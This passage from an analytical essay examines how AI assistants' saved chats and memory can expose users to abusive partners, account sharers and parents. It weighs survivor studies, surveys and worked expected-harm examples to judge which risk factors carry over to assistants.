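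Receiving an attack is also different from falling for it. The Gmail study measured who received malicious emails. *Comparing Victims of Phishing and Malware Attacks* (2015) describes an earlier analysis of phishing victims, in which the criminologist Leukfeldt found no clearly defined group at higher risk.

Most police forces in the United Kingdom use a checklist called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence) to judge whether an abuser will seriously harm a victim. *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) found that each item was at best a weak predictor of further victimisation. Officers' predictions using the form were little better than chance, and a statistical model built from the same answers did only modestly better.

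This result is limited because officers use the form with people who have already come to police attention over domestic abuse. Nearly all of them share the most important factor, a relationship with the attacker, so that factor can't distinguish one from another, though it could still distinguish them from the general public.

### Four conditions for harm

A remembered fact can hurt someone through an assistant only if four things happen: the assistant stores the fact, someone else gains access, the assistant reveals the fact, and the revelation hurts the person. Someone might gain access by stealing a password, by sharing the account as a relative, or by receiving an email containing the fact that the assistant sent to the wrong person.

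The first three conditions are matters of probability and the last is a matter of degree, so the expected harm is a product:

Expected harm = P(access) × P(stored) × P(revealed) × severity

Each probability is the chance that a condition is met given that all the earlier ones have been. This matters because the conditions aren't independent. For example, a husband is more likely than a stranger both to get into the account and to know what to ask.

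In this example, which uses invented numbers, two people have each told an assistant one damaging fact. One is a woman whose controlling partner knows her passcode, so the chance that he gets into her account is 0.6. The other is a local politician whom strangers harass online. The strangers don't have the password, and their chance of getting in is 0.02. For both people, the chance that the fact is stored is 0.5, the chance that the assistant reveals it is 0.8, and the severity of the harm is 10 on an arbitrary scale.

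For the woman, the expected harm is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4. For the politician, it is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.08.

These totals include harm that an intruder could have done without memory, by scrolling through old chats. Suppose the chance of revelation without memory were 0.5 instead of 0.8. The expected harm would then be 1.5 for the woman and 0.05 for the politician, and memory would account for the rest of each total.

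| Person | Expected harm with memory | Without memory | Added by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a controlling partner | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Politician | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Politician, with severity tripled | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

A leak about the politician could do far more damage because it would reach the newspapers, but tripling its severity brings the total to only 0.24, a tenth of the woman's. The leak would have to be 30 times as severe to match hers, because her partner is 30 times as likely to get in. Severity could outweigh a large difference in the likelihood of access if the attacker were a government and the likely result was detention or death.

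An audit of assistants can measure only some of the formula's terms. Jarin and colleagues measured storage and revelation, which depend largely on the product. They used invented people, who had no attackers and couldn't be hurt by a disclosure, so they couldn't measure access or severity, the two terms that the ten factors mostly affect. An assistant that reveals a great deal may do less harm to someone whose account nobody else can open than one that reveals less does to someone whose partner checks it every night.

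The formula covers one fact and one attacker at a time. A full estimate would have to add up the results for many facts and many attackers, and nobody has the data to do that. The formula is more useful for finding a term that is missing from an argument.

### Three tests of transfer

A factor transfers if it raises the risk of harm through assistants as it did through earlier technology. Three tests help decide whether it does.

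A factor passes the reach test if the same kind of attacker can get to the assistant. An abusive partner who can read text messages on an unlocked phone can usually open a chatbot on it too. An anonymous crowd that floods someone's social media page with insults has no obvious way into their chats. The crowd can still do harm, but that harm has little to do with the assistant.

Passing it isn't enough, because an attacker who can open the assistant can often open everything else. The added-exposure test compares the assistant with the phone or inbox the attacker could already search. If a man can read his wife's email and her assistant only repeats a hospital appointment from it, he has learned nothing new, though memory may have saved him some searching. If the assistant reveals a plan she never wrote down in any one message, the exposure is new. In the worked example, this is the difference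 between 2.4 and 1.5.

A factor passes the outcome test if people who have it actually suffer more harm through assistants than people who don't. This is the association described at the start of the section, applied to assistants. The older surveys can't establish it, but they can suggest whether a difference is likely, especially where they measured a similar act, such as an acquaintance hacking an account. If a factor passes the reach and added-exposure tests and there is no evidence on outcomes, it is reasonable to expect harm, but the harm has not been shown.

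### Weighing the evidence

A well-documented incident is the strongest evidence that a harm is real, because all four conditions must have occurred together at least once. But an incident can't show how common the harm is, and incidents that become public are rarely typical. A survey comparing people with and without a factor would be better for the outcome test.

Audits come next. They can measure exposure precisely and under conditions that other researchers can repeat, but they don't measure access or severity. User studies are weaker evidence of exposure, since people often misjudge what a product has stored. They are much better at showing what people confide, who else uses their accounts and what they fear.

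Even a large collection of online complaints can leave open whether a factor predicts harm. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of chatbots, and sorted the problems that users described. Unreliable answers were the most common complaint, and privacy was among the less frequent ones. To protect anonymity, the researchers collected very little information about who had written each post, so they could not check whether abuse survivors or refugees reported different problems from anyone else. Complaints may also miss some harms because the user doesn't know about them, as when someone's partner secretly reads their chats.

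Reasoning from how a feature works ranks last. It is often all that is available for a product that is a few months old, and it can be convincing when each of the four conditions is plausible. But a vivid story about one condition can distract from the fact that another is very unlikely.

### Are the factors only a guide for designers?

Warford and colleagues propose the ten factors as a checklist for designing technology and planning research, so they could fairly object to having them judged as a forecasting tool. They suggest that people who can't keep a device private might benefit from a way to hide selected activity on it, or from digital traces vague enough to deny. An engineer can act on this without knowing which users will be attacked. Even in the DASH form, *Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour Based Violence (DASH, 2009)*, Richards (2009) warns on the first page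 that risk assessment "is not a predictive process".

The objection holds for the strongest sense of "predict", which is identifying the individuals who will be harmed. It would be unfair to fault the framework for not doing that, and assistants can become safer without it. But the objection doesn't remove the need to show an association, because calling something a risk factor means claiming that people with it fare worse than people without it.

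Designers need that comparison too, because applying stronger security to everyone costs money and makes products harder to use. Simoiu and colleagues began their study from this problem, which also applies to memory. Asking for a passcode before every personalised answer would hinder a partner who picks up an unlocked phone, but it would also inconvenience everybody who has no such partner.

The DASH form also shows that a guide can be used as a forecast: police officers used it to grade how much danger a victim was in, even though its first page disclaims prediction. A company could similarly have an assistant score users for risk and adjust their privacy settings accordingly. The assistant would have to infer who was planning a divorce, hiding an illness or living in a country illegally, and an attacker could also find any record of the scores.

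## A personal relationship with the attacker

Of the ten factors, a personal relationship most obviously gives an attacker access to the user's assistant. A husband, mother or flatmate may only have to pick up the user's phone, without stealing a password as a stranger would have to. Most of the research on this factor concerns abusive partners.

*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) applies the term "intimate threat" to parents, children, friends, roommates and nannies as well as partners. Many of these privacy invasions are casual, and some are accidental. In one case, an internet-connected bathroom scale sent the weight of a man's secret lover to his partner's phone.

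Warford's team listed physical access, authority and detailed knowledge, and Levy and Schneier also stress emotion. Intimate attackers may act out of anything from love to jealousy, so they may put in effort that no thief would think worthwhile. As a bored child, Schneier opened a four-digit padlock at home by working through the 10,000 possible combinations, a number that would discourage a burglar. Authority can come from something as ordinary as paying the phone bill for everyone on the plan, and an attacker can use knowledge of an illness or an immigration problem as a threat.

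### Why security built against strangers fails

Most account security protects poorly against a partner, because it is designed for attackers who are somewhere else and know little about the account's owner. A partner may know her password because the couple once exchanged passwords as a sign of trust, and he certainly knows the name of her first pet, which is the answer to her security question. He can also see her phone's screen when a login code arrives.

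Fingerprint locks don't solve the problem. Levy and Schneier mention a woman who unlocked her husband's phone by placing his hand on the reader while he slept. Such a trick is often unnecessary because partners may already have registered their own fingerprints on the phone (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration*).

A password also does not protect a woman whose partner makes her type it. The website receives the correct password from the account holder on her usual phone, and Levy and Schneier doubt that any remote service could detect the partner's threat.

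Access to a phone is also usually all or nothing, depending on whether someone has the passcode, as Amirkhani, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) note in *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms*. A woman who gives her partner the code so that he can choose the music in the car has probably also given him access to her assistant.

### What survivors and professionals described

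In *Stories from survivors*, Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues (2017) interviewed 15 survivors of partner abuse and distinguished the phases of physical control, escape and life apart. They urged technology companies to make privacy and security functions easy to use and to leave users in control of them.

Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, spoke to a larger group and focused on what abusers do. Working with New York City's office against domestic violence, they held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, mostly case workers, social workers and lawyers, along with seven police officers. The survivors were all women aged 18 to 65, and only one said she still lived with her abuser.

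The abusers in these accounts seldom did anything technically difficult. Freed and colleagues call such an attacker a "UI-bound adversary" (UI means user interface), someone who has already got past the login and does harm through the same screens and buttons as the owner. Twenty-eight participants described victims who had shared passwords while the relationship was good. At least 16 reported abusers who went through a device when the victim wasn't looking. There were 47 accounts of tracking through location services, such as those that find a lost phone. The researchers heard of only three confirmed cases of spyware, though 15 participants suspected it. These are counts of who raised a topic, and a case worker may have had many clients in mind, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of abuse is.

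One survivor in the 2018 study had kept a journal on her device about the altercations at home. Her abuser said he needed to update the device, forced her to give him the password and deleted the journal. This is probably the study's closest equivalent to opening someone's assistant, because the journal was a private record she had written for herself. An assistant's memory can be a similar record, though the user may not know she is keeping one.

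Newer figures from Germany also show abusers using ordinary access much more often than specialised tools. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), an article by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, describes a survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services. They estimated that about half of the women who had come to them in the previous four weeks had experienced abuse involving technology.

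| Method | Mentions per 100 consultations involving technology |
|---|---|
| Signing in to the woman's accounts or using her phone (all forms) | 91.2 |
| Linking her messaging app to the abuser's own computer (one of those forms) | 24.3 |
| Bluetooth trackers | 6.3 |
| Stalkerware (apps that secretly monitor a phone) | 2.8 |

One consultation could produce several mentions, so the figures are not percentages. They are also the professionals' estimates rather than the women's own answers, and people with a special interest in the subject may have been more likely to take part. The survey report concludes that the true level is probably higher, partly because shame keeps some victims from mentioning the abuse.

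### Home devices as a precedent

Levy and Schneier report that abusers have used internet-connected cameras, thermostats, speakers and other home sensors to stalk, harass and monitor their partners. They cite an NPR survey of American shelters, in which 75% had helped survivors whose abusers eavesdropped on them with remote tools. KUOW's *Domestic abusers are weaponizing apps and in-home devices* cites a survey by the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American organisation, in which half of the service providers said that offenders used phone apps to stalk survivors. A provider could answer yes on the basis of a single client, so these percentages show that the abuse is widespread but not how many survivors it affects.

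One person in a household often chooses and installs these devices. Levy and Schneier cite research by Geeng and Roesner, who found that the person installing them often did not consult the others at home because they "did not consider them equal decision-makers". Many shared services also keep a usage history that a partner can read.

Assistants also keep a history, but they differ from smart home devices in what they record and who controls them. A camera or thermostat shows what a woman does, while an assistant may hold thoughts she has typed. The abuser often bought the home device and runs it, but the assistant account is usually hers. Abuse through home devices is therefore better evidence that abusers will exploit legitimate features than of how they would exploit an assistant's history.

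Levy and Schneier mention a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. Together, the analyses covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but they almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. A shortage of research on this kind of attacker is therefore no reason to be reassured.

### Whether abusers can reach the victim's assistant

The factor passes the reach test if survivors use assistants and abusers can open them. Survivors do use them. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a paper on how AI responds to coercive control (a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting), cites four papers on survivors who take their situations to chatbots, including general-purpose ones. Torek, a technology safety specialist at NNEDV, says in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* (2025) that survivors look for information about restraining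 orders, shelters, custody and safety planning. Torek's example of a question someone might ask is "Can my abuser see my phone records?"

Services for survivors assume that someone may be watching. The British National Domestic Abuse Helpline's *Use our chatbot* explains that the conversation disappears from the chatbot when the chat ends or the user presses the exit button, though helpline staff can see a temporary copy on a secure system. The helpline advises anyone who suspects that someone else can see her device to call from a safe phone instead of using the live chat. NNEDV's *Chat with Survivors* (2019) likewise tells advocates to begin each conversation by asking about the person's safety and whether anyone might be monitoring the device.

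General-purpose assistants save conversations by default. *AI's Next Safety Test* (D'Rosario, 2025) describes someone who asks a chatbot how to leave safely and then finds the question in a sidebar, where anyone who shares the device can read it. There is no quick-exit button. A temporary chat would keep the question out of the sidebar, but the user would have to think of that before asking. NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* warns survivors that most AI tools quietly store what people tell them.

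Survivors described abusers getting into their email and messaging apps by knowing a password, using an unlocked phone or demanding access. Abusers could get into an AI assistant in the same ways. None of these sources measures how often they do, but someone who can open one app on a phone can usually open another, so this factor easily passes the reach test.

### What an abuser could learn that the phone would not show

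The added-exposure test is harder to pass, because an abuser who has a woman's phone can already read her texts to her sister, open her email, look through her photographs and perhaps follow her location. How much exposure the assistant adds depends on what she has told it and nobody else, and on whether he has the phone at all.

#### A question about her plans or feelings

An assistant's memory can hold thoughts that the user has recorded nowhere else. A woman who knows that her partner reads her messages may not tell her friends that she is frightened of him, but may ask an assistant whether his behaviour counts as abuse. If he later opens the app and asks how she has been feeling, the reply could draw on that conversation and reveal fears he would not have found in her texts or email.

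A woman whose partner checks her phone every evening will probably confide less in anything on it, and an assistant can reveal only what it has received or inferred. Exposure is likely to be greatest for people who don't realise that the abuser can look. Freed and colleagues met several such people, including women who had joined a family phone plan without knowing how much it would show the abuser.

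#### A session she forgot

The objection depends on the abuser having the phone, but after a separation he may not. For example, a woman might move out and take her phone but leave behind a family laptop that is still signed in to her assistant. Her partner could no longer read her texts, but he could read the conversations she has with the assistant after she leaves, for as long as the session lasts.

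This resembles the linked messaging apps in the German survey. According to *Digital abuse by partners and family members*, such a link takes little time to set up and then runs in the background, largely unnoticed. The abuser may need the victim's unlocked phone only once.

Memory would make such a session more useful to him, because he could find out that she had a new job without reading every chat. If she has connected her email, he might also get answers based on her inbox without knowing the password that would otherwise keep him out.

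#### Disclosure under pressure

An abuser may demand the password or stand over his partner while she opens the app. Participants in the 2018 study described threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house."

A woman can know what the attacker will find in her text messages, because she can remember what she wrote to her sister. She can perhaps delete it beforehand, although gaps in a message history carry their own risks. She can't prepare in the same way for an answer that an assistant composes from many sources. Checking the assistant's memory page may not help, since it can leave out much of what the assistant would reveal. Memory may therefore leave her less able to decide what to give up and what to protect, even when he could have forced his way into every app on the phone.

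#### A survivor at a secret address

In the most serious case, a survivor has moved somewhere her former partner doesn't know. She has replaced her phone, left the shared plan and turned off location sharing, but she has kept her assistant account because it contains years of useful conversations. In the first few weeks she asks it which pharmacy is open late, whether a particular supermarket delivers and how to get to her daughter's new school by bus.

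None of these chats contains her address, but someone who got into the account could recognise the part of town from the places she named. Memory might make this easier by turning scattered mentions into a single statement about where she lives.

A case manager in the study by Freed and colleagues described an abuser who tracked a woman through an app on her phone and kicked in the front door of the building where the case manager worked. A phone tracker gives a far more precise location than a list of shops in an assistant's memory, but the list matters most once the tracker is gone. An overlooked assistant therefore adds the most risk for a survivor who has carefully secured everything else.

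#### How far the objection holds

The phases described by Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues help to show where the objection is strong. The entries below are reasoned expectations, not observations.

| Phase | How he might get in | What he could learn without the assistant | What the assistant could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical control | He picks up her phone or demands the passcode | Her messages, email, photographs and location | Fears and questions she told nobody else |
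| Escape | The same, perhaps with more suspicion | Messages to friends, travel bookings | A plan pieced together from separate chats |
| Life apart | A password he still knows, or a device she left signed in | Little, if she has secured her other accounts | Her neighbourhood, routine and present state of mind |

While the couple live together, the objection is largely right about ordinary facts, such as appointments and contacts. It is weaker for private thoughts, and it hardly applies after a separation, when he no longer has the phone. He is then less likely to gain access, but what he learns may be much more dangerous. If moving out reduced his chance of access from 0.6 to 0.06 (invented numbers) and nothing else changed, the information would have to be ten times as damaging for the expected harm to stay the same, and a secret address might well be that damaging.

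The factor therefore passes the added-exposure test, most clearly for survivors who live apart from the abuser. Some of that exposure comes from saved chats rather than from memory.

### Documented cases

Some people read their partners' chats with AI assistants. *The New Relationship Minefield* (Haupt, 2026), an article in TIME, reports that people are discovering painful secrets this way and includes therapists' advice on how to handle them. Lenta.ru's *Мужчина прочитал переписку жены с ChatGPT* ("A man read his wife's correspondence with ChatGPT", 2026) recounts an anonymous Reddit post about a husband who learned from the chats that lack of money was the reason his wife had not divorced him. The story is unverifiable and includes no allegation of abuse.

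Domestic-abuse organisations have mostly warned about a different route, exposure through legal proceedings. In 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, including deleted and temporary chats, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit. NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) warned that this could expose survivors who had believed their questions were private. Torek added that litigants often use digital evidence to attack a person's credibility or fitness. Neither describes a survivor whose chats had reached an abuser, and D'Rosario cites no incident in the argument about the sidebar either.

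Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on the "growing number of Americans" whose private conversations with chatbots have become public in court. Opponents in civil litigation, including divorce and custody disputes, can seek such records, so a former partner might try to obtain chats without access to the user's phone.

The evidence that assistants give survivors bad advice is more direct. In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, Ungless and Sastry (2026) analysed English-language conversations from two existing datasets in which people asked chatbots about ending relationships. They found that the advice put people at risk of harm, particularly those leaving a violent partner. *Same violence, different answer* cites an expert review of four models, two of them built for partner violence. The experts judged most of the answers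 on technology-facilitated abuse to be inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and 60% of the responses lacked critical safety warnings. Bad advice can cause harm even if the abuser never sees what the survivor told the assistant, so these findings provide little evidence about memory.

None of these eight works documents harm from an assistant's memory. Two report that partners read chats. The other six are about AI more generally. Of those, three warn about stored conversations, one covers chats in court, and two cover unsafe advice.

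Such a count can't show that memory is harmless. Abusers have no reason to report what they do, and a victim might notice only that her partner seems to know too much. This was why some participants in the 2018 study suspected spyware, and a victim today could easily blame spyware for something her partner had learned from her assistant. Cases may also be recorded in court files or by organisations such as the British charity Refuge, the Australian women's services network WESNET and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, without reaching the press.

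This factor has not met the outcome test, because no comparison shows that people with a controlling partner suffer more harm through assistants than people without one. The general survey by Thomas and colleagues counted accounts hacked by an acquaintance but did not compare people with and without abusive partners. Decades of partner abuse and several years of research on phones give strong reason to expect harm through memory, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

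### A partner who looks once

The husband in the Reddit story is a harder case than a stalker. Even if he has never threatened his wife, tracked her or demanded a password, and opened her chats on only one evening, he is still an intimate threat in Levy and Schneier's terms. They argue that designers should care about the involuntary disclosure whatever it reveals. In one survey they cite, 31% of participants admitted to looking through another person's phone without permission in the past year, and many of them probably don't think of themselves as attackers.

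Couples don't agree on where the boundary lies. Amirkhani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about phones and privacy in their relationships, and found that partners often deliberately avoid the subject, which the researchers call "privacy silence". Some thought privacy was unnecessary between partners, some assumed the other person would respect unspoken limits, and others feared an argument. Participants considered financial data among the most private kinds of content and streaming accounts among the least.

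Such unspoken rules are hard to apply to assistants, because one chat history can contain both a recipe and a confession. A man who borrows his wife's account to ask about dinner may get an answer that draws on something she never meant him to know. She could be just as exposed as if he had snooped.

Memory lets an assistant condense months of chats into one reply, so an attacker who opens the assistant once can learn what previously took sustained monitoring, but not what the victim does the following week.

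How much harm the same disclosure does depends heavily on the relationship. If the husband in the Reddit example is kind, learning that his wife stays for lack of money may lead to a miserable conversation and perhaps a fairer split of their money. If he is controlling, he could use what he learned to make sure she never has enough money to leave.

Software can't easily tell these men apart. Yang and colleagues built an Android prototype designed to detect both when someone other than the owner is using the phone and what that person is doing. They combined the two because people often borrow phones for innocent reasons, such as watching a video. In a controlled trial with 27 participants, the system had a false-positive rate of 7%. If that rate held in everyday use, 50 harmless sessions would produce three or four false alarms. The system also doesn't assess whether the person holding the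 phone means harm.

A personal relationship alone does little to predict who will be harmed, because almost everyone has a partner, relative or friend who could pick up their phone. Warford and colleagues define the factor more narrowly, since the person must be an attacker, but that may become clear only after the attack. A pattern of control would be more useful for prediction because it can appear earlier. One case manager told Freed and colleagues that many cases had begun with a partner who asked for a password and a victim who refused at first but eventually gave in. That is a plausible early sign, though the case manager would not have met the couples for whom the same request led to nothing worse.

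## Shared accounts, scarce resources and reliance on helpers

Many people share their accounts on purpose. A family may own one phone, students may split a subscription, and a man whose memory is failing may want his wife to keep his passwords. Even if nobody means any harm, an assistant on a shared account can reveal one person's confidences to another.

Four of the ten factors that Warford and colleagues identified often lead to this kind of sharing. People may share because it is customary (social norms), because they are short of money (resource or time constraints), or because they need help (reliance on a third party). Those who need help often need it because technology doesn't suit their disability, memory or age (underserved accessibility needs).

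Shared accounts, scarce resources and reliance on helpers are not intimate threats in themselves, because the other person need not be an attacker. But a helper can become an attacker without gaining any new access. For example, a daughter who pays her father's bills from his account could start paying her own from it without his permission.

### Sharing phones

Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women*, studied how women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh manage privacy on mobile phones. Families expected the women to share their phones or accounts. To keep some things private, the women locked particular apps, routinely deleted records and avoided using the phone in front of other people.

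In *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff*, Ahmed, Haque and colleagues (2019) studied phone sharing in Bangladesh and proposed a "tiered" phone with a shared account, so that people could lend their phone without giving access to everything on it. Researchers have also found similar sharing customs outside South Asia, among women in rural Greenland.

Lack of money, like custom, can lead people to share devices. People on low incomes may be unable to afford their own, and some depend on computers in public libraries.

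### How people share an assistant

OpenAI's terms of service forbid account sharing, but people do it anyway. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts for AI services, mostly ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 sharers at length. In the survey, 45% shared with family, 26% with friends, 23% with coworkers and 8% with strangers. About a fifth didn't know how many people used their account.

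The account sharers' most common rule was to respect each other's privacy, but they often left it unspoken. One married couple gave the researchers opposite answers about whether they could read each other's chats. Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted opening other people's chats. This was easy because the titles of recent chats were always visible and opening one often left no trace.

Their motives were mostly mild. Some were curious, some wanted to check that the account was free, and some were looking for better ways to phrase a request. But they sometimes found more personal material. A mother read what her child had typed after a scolding and felt it might have been better not to know. A woman learned that her brother had gastroenteritis and found this useful to know. One participant asked the chatbot to confirm that their girlfriend was to blame for an argument, and the girlfriend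 read the conversation and objected.

People who expected others to read their chats wrote more formally, left out sensitive details, deleted chats or used temporary ones. Some opened their own free accounts for private questions. A few preferred to share an account with strangers rather than friends because they felt less self-conscious.

The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and university forums, and everyone in the final sample shared an account. The study therefore can't show how common sharing is. The snooping figure is also self-reported, so the true number may be higher. Participants' reports do establish that private remarks reach other users, though the consequences they describe are mostly embarrassment and friction.

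### When nobody has to look

Song and colleagues studied chat histories that other users could open. A rule against reading those histories would not stop secrets from getting out through memory, because ChatGPT builds one profile of "the user" even when several people share the account.

Suppose three flatmates share a ChatGPT login, and one has asked it about her pregnancy, which she has told nobody about. Another flatmate asks for a week of dinner ideas, and the reply leaves out raw fish "because of the pregnancy". He can now infer that one of the other two is pregnant, even though he followed the flatmates' rule against opening each other's chats.

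Memory may therefore add the most risk where people behave well. In the formula for expected harm, the chance of access is 1 for everyone on a shared account. Suppose the chance that ChatGPT stores the secret is 0.5 and the severity is 10. These numbers and the chances of revelation below are invented.

| Flatmate | Chance of revelation without memory | With memory | Expected harm without memory | With memory | Added by memory |
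|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens other people's chats | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Reads everything | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.50 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

People who snoop are still a much greater danger overall, but a woman who has chosen considerate flatmates cannot rely on their good manners alone.

Evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from experimental systems. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on assistants that were built for one user but came to involve several people. Some assistants in homes, care settings and cars attributed one person's history to another. Shared voice assistants could reveal what one user had confided when someone else asked. In systems that kept a memory for several users, deleting information did not always remove it for all of them.

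The team searched five research databases for papers published between January 2022 and September 2026. They screened 3,470 titles and abstracts, read 237 papers in full and kept 48, then found ten more through Google Scholar and citations. Each of the 58 papers had to discuss an assistant organised around one user, involve at least one other person, and give evidence or reasoning for a resulting risk.

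The researchers divided the papers into 118 "risk instances", each a distinct way something could go wrong. The papers' own data supported 94 of these, and the other 24 rested on argument. The largest group, 52 instances, concerned information passing from one person to another.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the instances by how other people became involved. In the shared-use pathway, several people use the same assistant directly, through a family login, a shared conversation or a home device. The other four pathways cover assistants that contact people on a user's behalf, separate accounts that depend on the same underlying systems, information about non-users, and microphones or cameras that pick up bystanders.

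The review can't show how often sharing causes trouble, because a paper in which it caused none would probably not have met the inclusion criteria. The review also warns against reading its counts as rates. Eight of the 118 instances came from shared accounts, shared conversations or customised assistants, compared with 31 from workplaces and other organisations.

The review also reports that people on shared accounts censor their questions, delete their histories, move to private accounts or stop sharing. It cites only the Korean study for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

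### Accounts bought from strangers

Alzahrani and Sharma (2026), in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, found a riskier kind of sharing in Saudi Arabia. They interviewed eight young people aged 7 to 17, 13 parents and 10 teachers, and collected about 2,000 posts and comments from Reddit and X, of which 643 were relevant. Some users saved money by buying access to shared ChatGPT accounts advertised on X and in online shops.

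One buyer wrote on X that the chat history contained medical information and a girl's photographs. The buyer thought the girl probably didn't know anyone else was using the account. The buyer's post is the only evidence of this exposure, and it doesn't show whether anyone misused the pictures.

The case complicates the Korean participants' preference for strangers, because a stranger may still be able to identify the user. A stranger who reads an embarrassing question may not know who asked it, whereas a brother would know at once. But a photograph identifies someone immediately, and an accumulated memory could do so gradually, since details such as a job, a home town and an illness might together point to one person even if each is harmless alone.

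Saudi families also tend to treat privacy as belonging to the whole household, so one member's disclosure reflects on the rest. A teacher described a girl who had told a chatbot about her parents' separation. If she had been using a bought account, strangers could have learned about the separation even though neither parent had told the chatbot anything.

### What parents can see and change

Children rely on their parents for safety, and some use a parent's login. In the Saudi interviews, one child used their mother's account, and a seven-year-old shared ChatGPT with her mother, brother and sister. Besides exposing chats, sharing an account can let family members delete or change them by accident. In *Please Add a Chat Lock to Protect Important Conversations*, J.E., a self-described ten-year-old, asked OpenAI for a way to lock chats because this sometimes happened.

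OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes an official alternative to shared accounts for teenagers. The parent and teenager have separate accounts, and either can invite the other to link them. The parent can then turn off saved memories, voice, image generation or health features. The parent can also set quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and decide whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. The teenager can see these settings but can't change them.

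Linking doesn't let the parent read anything the teenager writes. OpenAI may notify the parent if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or if it deactivates the account over conversations about violence. The notification briefly describes the type of concern and contains no transcript. Either side can end the link at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

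The informal arrangement therefore exposes far more than the official one.

| What the parent can do | Teenager's own linked account | Parent's login, shared with the teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Read the teenager's chats | No | Yes |
| Ask ChatGPT what it remembers | No | Yes |
| Turn off saved memories | Yes, for the teenager | Yes, for everyone on the account |
| Receive a teen safety notification | Yes, in limited situations | No, because there is no linked teen account |

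These entries assume that the parent doesn't also pick up the teenager's phone. The memory switch controls saved memories, but the list of parental settings has no separate switch for chat-history memory.

Google gives parents of younger children more control than OpenAI does. Alzahrani and Sharma explain that parents use Family Link, Google's parental-control service, to decide whether a child under 13 can use the Gemini app and to manage the child's Gemini settings. OpenAI's account linking starts at 13 and needs the teenager's agreement, which is reasonable for a 16-year-old but doesn't help the seven-year-old who uses her family's ChatGPT account.

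### A closeted teenager on a parent's account

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old boy is gay and hasn't told his parents. He uses his mother's paid ChatGPT account for homework. One night he asks it how other boys have come out to their families, then deletes the chat. ChatGPT may already have saved a note that the user is gay and nervous about telling the family.

A week later his mother asks for help planning a visit to her own parents, and the reply suggests that the trip might be a good time to come out to them. She never wrote anything about coming out, and he is the only other person who uses the account, so she can work out without snooping that the suggestion is based on his chats.

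The boy had few good ways to prevent it. Asking his mother not to read his chats would not have stopped the answer, and it might have made her wonder why. He could have deleted the note if he had known to look for it. Turning memory off would have changed her settings too. A temporary chat would have helped if he had thought of it in time.

Her paying for the account also matters. A Korean account owner who paid the whole cost told Song and colleagues that this justified keeping "full control", including the right to delete anything. A parent could easily feel the same way and see nothing wrong with looking through the account.

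A free account of his own would be much safer. Even if he linked it to his mother's, she couldn't read his chats. If reviewers saw a serious risk of self-harm, she might get a notification that there was a concern, but it wouldn't include his words. She would presumably ask what was wrong, and he would have to decide how much to tell her.

His mother finds out because they share the account, but how much he suffers depends on stigma, in this case her attitude to gay people. If she is accepting, the worst harm may be that he didn't get to choose when she found out.

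### The case for parental oversight

Parents have serious reasons to want to see more. In *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 344 chat logs from 11 participants, 30,305 Reddit posts and comments, and 153 incident reports. They identified 84 kinds of risk, including emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm. They cite a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with an AI companion as an example of what can happen when guardians don't recognise the danger in time.

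One theme, in which a chatbot exploits a young person's immaturity, appeared only in the chat logs. A parent who relied on news reports, or on what teenagers say publicly, could have missed it. This is good evidence that the content of chats can matter, even though there were few participants.

Many parents also know little about what their children do with AI. In *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024), parents often told interviewers that their children never used generative AI or used only ChatGPT, while the children described much wider use. *What Parents Can See* (2026) cites research in which only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months. Looking at a child's conversations can help, as when one Saudi parent discovered from shared ChatGPT conversations that her child was being bullied by friends.

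But reading a child's chats informs parents only as long as the child writes candidly. Another child in the Saudi study was afraid of parents seeing the history and thought ChatGPT shouldn't save chats at all. The Korean adults who expected others to read their chats left things out or moved to private accounts. A teenager can do the same, and the parent would then see only chats about homework.

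How much a parent can see of a child's conversations should depend largely on the child's age. A seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT how to make up with her siblings loses little if her mother reads the question, and her mother may be able to help. A 16-year-old has more to lose if a parent reads her questions, and is better able to go elsewhere.

Even a parent who favours close oversight has reason to dislike a shared memory, because a remark that resurfaces in a travel plan lacks the context of its original chat. OpenAI's parental notifications are a reasonable compromise for teenagers, though the company acknowledges that they may miss some concerns.

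### Carers and the people they help

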